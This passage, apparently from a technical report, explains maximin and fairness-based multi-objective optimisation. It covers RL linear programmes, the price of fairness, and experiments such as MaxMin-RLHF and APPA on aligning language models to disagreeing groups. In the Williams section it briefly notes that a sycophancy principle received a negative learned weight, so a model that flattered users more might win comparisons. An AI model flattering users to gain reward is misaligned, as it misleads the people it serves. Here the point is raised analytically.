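In reinforcement learning, the designer can replace a lottery over policies with a single policy. Park and colleagues describe a policy by its visitation frequencies d(s, a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The return on objective k is linear in these frequencies:

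Jₖ = Σ d(s, a) rₖ(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and rₖ is the reward for that objective. A set of frequencies is attainable if none is negative and the visits balance. That is, the visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. These conditions are linear too, so maximising t subject to Jₖ ≥ t is a linear programme. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total for that state. Averaging the frequencies of two policies gives a third policy whose returns are the averages of theirs.

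The designer can solve this programme only if every reward and transition probability is known, which is not the case when a system learns by trial and error. Park and colleagues therefore work with the dual problem, which looks for the least favourable weights, those that make the best weighted return as low as possible. For any fixed weights, finding the best weighted return is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They prove that this return is a convex function of the weights, so repeatedly moving downhill leads to the least favourable weights. The function's slope with respect to one weight is the best policy's return on that objective, if that policy is unique. Each downhill step moves weight towards the worst-served objective, much as the reweighting method does.

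Even with the right weights, an ordinary learning program usually produces a deterministic policy, which in the earlier one-state problem can give one objective zero return. Adding a reward for randomness, equal to α times the policy's entropy, remedies this. The probability of each action then becomes proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the weighted return from taking that action and continuing optimally. The weights now determine a single policy, and the best weighted return becomes a smooth function of them.

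In the one-state problem, each of the two useful actions gets a probability of

1 / (2 + exp(−1/(2α)))

With α = 0.1 this is 0.498, and each objective receives 14.98 of the attainable 15. With α = 1 it is 0.384, and each receives 13.8. A smaller α gives both objectives more when the weights are exact, but it makes the policy very sensitive to errors in them. If the program learns weights of 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, the worse-served objective receives 13.5 with α = 1, 10.6 with α = 0.1 and only 0.07 with α = 0.01. The entropy term therefore resolves the ambiguity only if the learned weights are accurate enough for the chosen α.

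The full algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights. To estimate the slope, it makes copies of the learned Q function, updates each copy once with slightly different weights, and fits a straight line to the results. Park and colleagues found that about 20 copies were enough in their traffic-light task. Returns in that task are negative because they measure waiting time. The worst road's return was −1,455 with their method, −1,837 for a program that learned from the minimum of its estimated returns, and −2,397 for a program trained on the average reward.

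Holding the weights equal, with nothing else changed, widened the gap between the busy and quiet roads. This is better evidence for the reweighting than the maze experiment. In the maze, the program trained on the average reward collected 0.76 objects of the first type and 2.56 of the second, compared with 0.96 and 2.88 for the reweighting method. Both methods' targets have the same best policy in the maze, so the difference must come from how well the programs learned. The program that learned from minimums collected only 0.64 and 0.60. If its estimates all start at zero, the minimum stays at zero until the program happens to collect both types of object, which is rare early in training.

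### How much experience a concave target needs

The minimum is one of many concave functions that a designer might apply to a policy's returns, along with the soft minimum and power means with exponents below 1. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much experience a program needs to maximise such a function. The programs they study improve a policy by following the function's slope, which weights each objective by how much the function would rise if that objective's return rose slightly. The right weights depend on the true returns, which the program can only estimate from a batch of trial runs.

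Errors in those estimates do not cancel, because the weights are not linear in the returns. Suppose we maximise the minimum itself, with two objectives whose true scores are 0.72 and 0.74, and the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.02. About 16% of batches will then put all the weight on the objective that scores 0.74, so the average slope gives it a weight of about 0.16 when it should have none. Averaging more batches of the same size won't correct this.

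Larger batches reduce the bias only slowly. Under Ganesh and Aggarwal's basic assumptions, the upper bound on the bias is proportional to one over the square root of the batch size. Earlier methods of this kind therefore needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to come within ε of the best value, while reinforcement learning with a single reward needs only on the order of 1/ε². Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of samples needed by 10,000 for the earlier methods and by 100 for a single reward.

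Their paper closes this gap with a *multi-level* estimate. The program starts with weights based on a single trial run, then draws a batch of two runs with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8 and so on, up to a limit. It calculates the weights from the whole batch and from the first half of it, multiplies the difference by the batch size, and adds the result to its starting weights. On average, these corrections give the estimate the same bias as one from the largest allowed batch. With a limit of 1,024 runs, the average batch has only about ten. However, the estimate is noisier, and its variance grows with the logarithm of the limit.

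Ganesh and Aggarwal also prove that ordinary batches achieve the faster rate if the function is smooth enough, because the bias then falls in proportion to the batch size. The exact minimum satisfies neither version of their assumptions, because its weights jump from one objective to the other where two returns are equal, which is often where the maximin solution lies. A soft minimum does satisfy them, but it needs β ≈ 69 to stay within 0.01 of the true minimum of two scores, and its weights then change so quickly near equal scores that the constants in the guarantee become large.

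The guarantee also concerns the average result over all the policies produced during training. A designer who picks one of them at random gets that result in expectation, but the last policy could be worse. The reweighting method instead avoids the bias by fixing the weights before each round. This makes the round's target linear, so unbiased errors in the scores average out.

### Searching without a gradient

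In the tax society, the designer has no formula for the scores and no slope to follow, and can only find a setting's scores by simulating it. Montes and Sierra therefore used a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a population of candidates by selection and recombination. It only needs to compare candidates, so the kinks in the minimum do not matter.

The search starts with a population of 100 random settings of the twelve numbers. To score a setting, the program simulates 500 paths of ten steps each. It then picks two parents, each time drawing two settings at random and keeping the better one. The offspring's numbers lie between the parents' numbers or slightly outside that range, and the program adjusts them so that the five shares of the common fund still add up to one. Once there are enough offspring, they replace the old population, except that the five best old settings take the place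 of the five worst new ones. The search stops when a score passes 0.9, after 50 generations without improvement, or after 500 generations in total.

Scoring one full generation takes 50,000 simulated runs, so 500 generations would take 25 million. Montes and Sierra consider a search that would need less computation, starting from no policy and optimising one parameter at a time. They could justify it only if adding a norm never lowered the score, whichever others were already in place. They tested the equality, fairness and product systems, and only the equality system had this property. They recommend methods like the genetic algorithm for larger societies too, although they expect the computation required to grow and leave open how fast.

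A genetic search gives no proof that it has found the best system. The designer can run it several times from different starting populations, or add a known good system to the starting population. Including the product system, for instance, would start the maximin search with a minimum of about 0.71.

Another approach is to map the Pareto front first and then choose a system from it. Algorithms for this keep a varied set of candidates that do not dominate one another. NSGA-II, one of the most widely used, ranks candidates by how many layers of better candidates lie above them, and breaks ties in favour of those in less crowded regions. Riad and colleagues compared it with three other algorithms on their version of the tax society. They ran each algorithm 30 times and measured the results by hypervolume, the size of the region between the candidates and a bad reference point, so a higher figure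 means a better front. The figures are comparable only within a column.

| Algorithm | Mean hypervolume, two values | Mean hypervolume, five values |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.322 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.343 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.386 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 0.378 |

With two values, the first three algorithms are statistically tied. With five, NSGA-II comes last and MOMBI2 is close to the top. A designer should therefore try more than one algorithm, because the best one for two values may not be the best for more.

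A designer can use one mapped front to find the maximin system, the system with the best weighted sum and the systems that meet any floor, which is useful while people are still arguing about the rule. But most of the search goes to systems that maximin would never choose, and the true maximin system may lie between two of the points found. The problem gets worse with more values. With five values the front can have four dimensions, so the 210 candidates that Riad and colleagues used amount to fewer than four along each. Someone who has already settled on maximin can use a rough front as the starting population for a direct search.

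### Noise in the scores

Scores from simulations are estimates, and the lower of two estimates is biased even when each is correct on average. Suppose a system serves two values equally well, and the estimates X and Y have independent normal errors with standard error σ. Their minimum is

min(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 − |X − Y|/2

The first term is correct on average. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of σ√2, so its average absolute size is 2σ/√π. The minimum is too low by half of that on average, which is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. With five equally served values the bias is about 1.16σ, and with twenty it is 1.87σ. If one value is clearly the lowest, there is almost no bias, because errors rarely change which value is lowest. The bias therefore counts against the balanced systems that maximin tends to favour.

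In the tax society this effect is small. If the evaders' outcomes are independent, the maximin system's fairness score has a standard error of about 0.01. Even if equality were just as noisy, the estimated minimum would be too low by only about 0.005.

Picking the winner from many candidates creates a larger bias in the opposite direction, because the candidate with the highest estimate has probably been overestimated. If 100 candidates had the same true minimum and their estimates had independent errors of 0.01, the winner's estimate would be too high by 0.025 on average, rising to 0.032 with 1,000 candidates. Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the bias, but the later generations of a genetic search may contain many near-copies of the same good setting. Montes and Sierra say that keeping the five best settings guarantees that the best alignment never falls from one generation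 to the next. With noisy scores, this guarantee covers only the recorded estimate, not the true alignment. If the program keeps that estimate, an overestimated setting stays in the population until one with a higher estimate displaces it.

The remedy is to score the winner again on runs that were not used in the search. Riad and colleagues ran their Monte Carlo sampling after each search had finished, so luck in the search should not affect their final figures. Re-scoring several finalists and picking the best brings back a smaller version of the same bias, so the published score should then come from a third set of runs.

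It is also better to publish each value's score and standard error than the minimum alone. The designer can calculate a 95% lower confidence limit for each value and report the lowest as a 95% lower limit for the true minimum. This needs no correction for the number of values, because the limit for the value that is truly worst served exceeds that value's true score only 5% of the time, and the lowest limit is never above that value's limit.

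Montes and Sierra report minimum scores of 0.74 for the maximin system and 0.71 for the product system, without standard errors. Rounding alone could put the lead anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04. The product system's minimum is its equality score, and 0.71 is probably close to the true value because the search did not select that system for a high minimum. The maximin system was selected for a high minimum, so its 0.74 is more doubtful. If equality varies little between runs, luck would mainly have raised the maximin system's fairness score, and the lead would disappear if its true fairness were 0.71 or lower.

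That would be an overestimate of three standard errors if the evaders' outcomes are independent, but only one if all the evaders in a run have the same outcome. The simulation determines separately whether each evader is caught, so the outcomes are more likely to be close to independent. An overestimate of three standard errors would be very unlikely for a single system chosen in advance. It is less surprising for the winner among thousands of scored settings, so the lead would probably shrink on new runs and might vanish.

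Ten thousand fresh runs of each system would be enough to settle the question. The standard error of the maximin system's fairness score would be about 0.002 if outcomes are independent and 0.007 if they are shared, and either is small enough to detect a lead of 0.03. The total of 20,000 runs is less than half of what a single generation of the original search used.

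## What the worst-served value gains and what the average loses

Raising the lowest score usually lowers the average, and a designer needs to know by how much. Operations researchers have a standard measure of this loss and have proved how large it can be. Experiments with language models show what happened when developers tried to serve groups of people who disagree.

### The price of fairness

Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced the *price of fairness* in 2011 for planners who divide scarce resources among several parties. It is the share of the highest attainable total that a fair rule gives up:

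price = (highest total − total under the fair rule) / highest total

Values can take the place of the parties as long as no score is negative.

They proved upper limits on the price for two rules. *Max-min fairness* looks at the fraction of its own best attainable score that each party receives, and applies leximin to those fractions. *Proportional fairness* maximises the product of the scores. If n parties all have the same best attainable score, the price is at most

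max-min: 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²
proportional: 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

| Parties | Max-min fairness | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |

The limits also require the set of attainable scores to be convex and compact. This condition holds when the designer can use lotteries over a finite list of systems.

The max-min limit follows from a lottery that the designer could always hold. Scale the scores so that each value's best is 1, and let S be the highest total that any system reaches. The designer draws that system with probability p and otherwise draws one of n specialists, each of which scores 1 on its own value. The system with the highest total contributes at most p to any value's expected score, so the specialists can bring every value up to exactly p if their probabilities add up to enough. That requires

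np = pS + (1 − p), so p = 1/(n + 1 − S)

Max-min fairness does at least as well as this lottery, so its total is at least n/(n + 1 − S). As a fraction of S, this bound is n/(S(n + 1 − S)), which is smallest when S = (n + 1)/2, where it equals 4n/(n + 1)². Max-min fairness therefore loses at most a fraction 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² of S.

With ten values, the loss can come very close to the limit. Suppose one system scores 1 on the first five values and 0 on the other five, and each of the other five has a specialist system that scores 1 on it and 0 on everything else. Max-min fairness draws each of the six systems with probability 1/6, so every value has an expected score of 1/6 and the total is 1.67. The first system alone has a total of 5, so the loss is 66.7%. Proportional fairness draws the first system half the time and each specialist a tenth of the time. The expected score is then 0.5 on the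 first five values and 0.1 on the other five, for a total of 3 and a loss of 40%.

Maximin can also leave the average unchanged, even when the values conflict. Suppose a designer divides a fixed budget among ten values and each value's score is its share of the budget. Every gain for one value is then a loss for another, but the scores always sum to 1, so an equal split doesn't lower the average. The average falls sharply when the same effort produces much more total alignment for some values than for others.

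*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) confirms that some set of candidates reaches the 2011 limit for max-min fairness whenever the parties' best scores are equal. The limit for proportional fairness is exact only when the number of parties is a perfect square. For two parties, the largest possible loss under proportional fairness is 6.7% of the total. This loss occurs, for example, with two systems that score about (1, 0.27) and (0, 1). A lottery that draws the first system 68% of the time maximizes the product of the two parties' expected scores, but its expected total is 1.18, compared with 1.27 for always choosing the first system.

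When the best scores differ, the loss in the average can be much larger. According to the same manuscript, the loss is largest when one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little. Suppose one party could gain 1,000 units and nine others 1 unit each, and the planner can serve only one of the ten. Giving everyone the same fraction of their best means giving each a one-in-ten chance. The expected total is then 100.9, so about 90% of the attainable 1,000 is lost. This is less of a danger for alignment scores on a common bounded scale, unless some values can barely rise above zero.

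A designer who rules out lotteries has no such guarantee. If the ten-value example also included a system that scored 0.01 on every value, maximin would select it over the system with a total of 5 and give up 98% of that total.

These are worst cases, and the loss in a real problem may be far smaller. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites a 2014 study by Dickerson and colleagues that found a small loss from fairness in the standard model of kidney exchange.

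### What the tax society pays

Moving from the product system to the maximin system raises the minimum in the tax society by 0.03 and lowers the mean by 0.055, from 0.795 to 0.74. Wealth becomes slightly more equal, and about 0.7 fewer of the ten evaders finish in the poorest fifth.

As a proportion of the product system's mean, the loss depends on where the scale starts.

| Scale | Mean, product system | Mean, maximin system | Proportion lost |
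|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores, −1 to +1 | 0.795 | 0.740 | 6.9% |
| Rescaled, 0 to 1 | 0.898 | 0.870 | 3.1% |
| Share of the attainable gain | 0.787 | 0.765 | 2.7% |

Montes and Sierra never searched for the setting with the highest mean, so the true price could be higher than any of these figures.

When each value is scored by the share of its attainable gain that it receives, both values have the same best score, as the 2011 limits require. The lottery that gives each value a share of about 0.73 lowers the average by about 7% from its maximum, compared with a limit of 11.1% for two values.

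The designer still has to decide whether the gain is worth the loss. Suppose they rank systems by a mixture of the minimum and the mean, with weight λ on the minimum. The maximin system wins if

0.03λ > 0.055(1 − λ)

which means that λ must exceed about 0.65. On the scale of shares, the lowest score rises by 0.049 and the mean falls by only 0.021, so a weight of about 0.30 is enough. A designer who cares equally about the minimum and the mean would therefore keep the product system on the published scale and adopt the maximin system on the other. If fresh runs showed that the lead in the minimum was partly luck, the required weight would rise on both scales.

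### One reward model for people who disagree

Developers of language models face a similar choice when people disagree about what a good answer is. They usually train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the language model then learns to give answers with high predicted rewards. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version.

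Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model cannot serve diverse groups. It fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 20% prefer B. The reward model learns a preference of 0.8 for A, a difference in reward of ln 4, or about 1.39. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and the penalty for moving away from it has a strength of 0.1, the trained model prefers A by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the people who prefer B almost never get it.

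Their theorem concerns the gap between the reward that a group gets from the shared model and what it would get from a model trained for that group alone. For group u, it states that

gap ≥ C × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from everyone else's, and C is a positive constant that depends on the training set-up. With the other terms equal, the lower limit is four times as large for a group with 20% of the population as for one with 80%.

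Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't show that another way of training a shared model would close the gap. When two groups want incompatible answers, any single model, including one trained by maximin, falls short for at least one of them. The choice of rule affects how the shortfall is divided.

A single reward model is also less biased towards the majority than the example with two answers suggests. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (June 2026), explains that with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the reward model, this kind of training ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative. Ranking by Borda score is a voting rule that tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones.

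Suppose 60% of people rank four answers in the order A, C, D, B, and 40% rank them B, C, D, A. Answer C beats a randomly chosen rival 67% of the time and A does so 60% of the time, so C gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to C. With an 80–20 split, A's score rises to 80% and overtakes C's. A minority can therefore do reasonably well if it is large enough and both groups accept one of the answers as a compromise.

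The result depends on which answers are compared. Without D, which is nobody's first choice, A scores 60% and C only 50%, even with the 60–40 split. Halpern and colleagues discuss a related weakness, which is that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and adding copies can change the rewards of other answers. They also point out that many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority vote. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example with four answers, A wins all three of its contests, so it ranks above the compromise.

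### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward function for each group and then maximising the lowest expected reward:

maximise over models: min over groups u of E[reward for group u] − β × (distance from the original model)

In each round of training, the program calculates every group's average reward and updates the model to raise the lowest one. The minimum is therefore a minimum of averages, like Montes and Sierra's.

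The program infers the groups from the data. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The program assigns each person to the model that best predicts their comparisons, retrains each model on the comparisons from the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

The first test of the method trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. The majority, with 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. A model trained with a single reward wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the max-min model wrote short, positive ones. Since a review can easily be both, the experiment shows that a single reward can neglect a minority even when the two groups' preferences hardly conflict.

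A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 stood in for the human annotators. In the pair tested for accuracy, the single reward model predicted 70% of the minority's choices correctly when the groups were equal in size. This fell to 49% when the majority was twice as large as the minority and 42% when it was ten times as large, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

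GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answers were better than the original model's, according to each group's preferences. The table shows the published win rates averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | Win rate, first group (%) | Win rate, second group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min, two reward models | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| One reward model, groups equal | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
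| One reward model, 6:1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.0 | 45.4 |

The second group is the minority wherever the groups differ in size. At a ratio of ten to one, training with a single reward gave the minority worse answers than the original model did. Max-min training improved the answers for both groups, so on these figures the minority gained without any loss to the majority.

This comparison overstates the benefit of the max-min rule, however. As Chakraborty and colleagues describe the data, the two reward models learned from equal numbers of users, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward model trained on equal numbers. The second group's advantage then shrinks from about 12 percentage points to 4. The max-min model also has a higher average across the two groups, 56.9% against 54.0%, which could not happen if the other model had maximised that average. Having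 two reward models instead of one may account for much of the difference. To separate this effect from that of the max-min rule, the researchers would have had to train a model on the average of the two learned rewards.

The test also had only 50 questions, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points if the judgements are independent. The 12-point difference, averaged over the three pairs, has a standard error of about 6 points.

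### When the rule made no difference

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) suggests that separate reward models can help whatever rule combines them. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on each of about a dozen principles, such as factuality, empathy and conciseness, and Williams trained a separate reward model on each set of comparisons. Because the objectives were principles, the experiment is closer to a choice among values than to one among groups of people.

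Williams combined the scores in seven ways:

- a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human choices
- the minimum
- a soft minimum
- a low quantile, which depends on the lowest third of the scores
- the median
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the scores
- the geometric mean

When Williams trained GPT-2-medium with each of the seven rules and asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the answers, all seven did much better than a single reward model. He called the differences among the seven "indistinguishable from noise". He notes that Bakker and colleagues also found little practical difference between such rules in 2022, in a rather different experiment.

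The choice of rule may still matter. GPT-4-Turbo judged which answer was better overall, which could miss a large gain on one principle that came with small losses on the others. A fairer test of the minimum would have compared how well each trained model served its worst-served principle.

An overall judgement can hide a loss on one value. When Williams fitted the weighted sum to human choices, the principle about sycophancy got a negative weight, because people tended to prefer the more sycophantic answer. A designer who listed that principle presumably wanted less flattery, yet a model that flattered more might have won more comparisons. Williams suggests setting the weight to zero or a positive number by hand, although this slightly reduces agreement with the human choices.

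He took the minimum separately for each answer, which may also have blurred the comparison, because a principle that did well on average could still determine the reward for many answers. Bradley–Terry training also leaves the constant in each principle's scores open, so unless a developer sets these constants, the lowest score may just belong to the principle whose scale starts lowest.

### When an adaptive rule beat the minimum

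A more recent experiment used the same group rewards throughout and varied only the rule. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained three small language models (Gemma-2-2B from Google DeepMind, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Qwen3-0.6B from Alibaba) to predict how different groups answer survey questions. In one data set the groups were countries, and in the other they were sections of the US population, such as Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes.

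For each question, a model either estimated the percentage of a typical group that would choose each option or ranked the options by popularity. It gave one answer for all groups, and each group's reward measured how closely the answer matched that group's views.

Srewa and colleagues compared the average of the groups' rewards, the minimum, and an adaptive rule of their own. The adaptive rule keeps a running average hᵤ of each group's reward and gives the group a weight proportional to

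exp((1 − hᵤ)/0.1)

A group with a running average of 0.7 gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group with an average of 0.8. The rule multiplies each reward by its group's weight, averages the exponentials of these products and takes the logarithm of that average. When the weighted rewards are small, the result is close to a weighted sum, so the rule resembles the reweighting method. The rule switches to the plain average if the groups' rewards on each question are almost equal.

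The table gives the ranking results on questions kept out of training. A score of 1 means the model's ranking matches a group's ranking exactly. "Mean" is the average score across groups, and "lowest" is the score of the worst-served group.

| Groups and model | Average rule: mean | Average rule: lowest | Minimum rule: mean | Minimum rule: lowest | Adaptive rule: mean | Adaptive rule: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
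| Countries, Gemma | 0.469 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.420 | 0.511 | 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.451 | 0.431 | 0.536 | 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.416 | 0.353 | 0.422 | 0.409 | 0.442 | 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma | 0.518 | 0.309 | 0.500 | 0.312 | 0.503 | 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.475 | 0.270 | 0.434 | 0.294 | 0.499 | 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen | 0.424 | 0.210 | 0.428 | 0.237 | 0.450 | 0.230 |

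Compared with the average rule, the minimum rule raised the lowest score in all six cases, by 0.031 on average. It lowered the mean by 0.020 on average, or about 4%, although in three cases the mean rose slightly. This is a better trade-off than moving from the product system to the maximin system in the tax society.

The minimum rule did less well when the models had to estimate percentages. For Gemma on the country data, the worst-served country scored 0.808 with the minimum rule, 0.812 with the average rule and 0.843 with the adaptive rule. The rules ranked in the same order for Llama. For Qwen, the minimum rule beat the average rule, 0.786 to 0.706, but the adaptive rule was again the best, at 0.809.

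The adaptive rule's lowest score was also higher than the minimum rule's in four of the six ranking cases. This could not have happened if the minimum rule had found the model with the highest possible lowest score, so either the rule was optimizing a different target or training did not reach the target.

The minimum rule's target in training was probably different from the one used in testing. *APPA* gives no formula for the rule, but during training every rule turns the groups' rewards for a single answer into one number, so the minimum rule presumably took the lowest reward for each answer. In testing, the researchers averaged each group's scores over all the questions and then took the lowest average. Taking the minimum for each answer favours a compromise on every question, even when a group that loses on one question would gain on the next. The adaptive rule comes closer to the target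 used in testing because its weights depend on running averages.

This mismatch can't explain the whole difference. The average rule is meant to maximize the mean, yet the adaptive rule had a higher mean in at least ten of the twelve combinations of data, task and model, and the order of averaging doesn't affect a plain mean. In three of the six ranking cases, the worst-served group also did slightly worse after training with the minimum rule than before. For Llama on the country data, that group's score fell from 0.450 to 0.431. Some of the difference must therefore come from how well the training worked or how well its results carried over to new questions.

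The results also count against the mismatch as the main cause. The mismatch should matter most when the groups' rewards differ widely on the same question. Srewa and colleagues measure this difference with an index that equals 1 when all the groups get the same reward. The index implies that, after training with the minimum rule, the groups' rewards for estimating percentages on the country data differed by only about 2% of their mean. Yet the adaptive rule's lowest score there was 0.023 to 0.035 higher than the minimum rule's. For ranking with the US groups, the typical difference was about two thirds of the mean, but the minimum rule matched or slightly beat the adaptive rule.

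The index should be read with some caution. On the country data, the average rule's index for estimating percentages is lower than the minimum rule's by 0.030 in eight of nine comparisons across three models and three measures of similarity, a surprisingly regular gap for separate training runs. The tables also give only one figure per combination, without standard errors, so differences of 0.01 or less may be noise.

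A direct test would add a fourth rule that trains on whichever group has the lowest running average, as MaxMin-RLHF does. If that rule matched the adaptive one, the problem with the existing minimum rule would probably be how it takes the minimum. If it did no better than the existing minimum rule, the problem would more likely be that both rules ignore every group but one at each step.

### Who counts as a group

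Chakraborty and colleagues never trained for more than two groups at once. If every group has the same highest achievable score and the optimisation is exact, max-min fairness can lower the average score of two groups by at most 11.1% from its maximum. For 40 groups the limit is 90.5%, so a small loss with two groups is weak evidence that the loss would be small with 40. Srewa and colleagues used more groups, but their models had at most three billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions. It is still unclear how much the average would fall for a larger model writing long answers for many groups.

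The results also depend on using models in place of people. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in the Tulu2 experiment and judged the answers, so any error about what a group wants could affect the training and the test in the same way. In *APPA*, another model estimated each group's views because many countries lacked answers to some questions. A high score for the worst-served country means close agreement with those estimates, which may be least reliable for the groups with the least data.

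Whoever defines the groups decides whose bad results can count. Suppose a group has 40 members, of whom 36 get a reward of 0.6 and four get 0.1. The group's average is 0.55, so maximin would give priority to another group in which everyone gets 0.5. Srewa and colleagues fixed their groups in advance, and several of the US groups overlap, so the same person can be a man, a Protestant and a Republican. People with an unusual combination of traits may do badly in a way that doesn't show up in any group's average.

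Inferring the groups from people's choices avoids relying on demographic labels, but the developer still has to specify how many groups to look for. Chakraborty and colleagues' program correctly sorted all the simulated users from two distinct groups after four rounds. Real people may agree with one group about tone and with another about length. If the developer asks for two groups when there are three, the smallest may be merged into a larger one, where its members again count only as part of an average.
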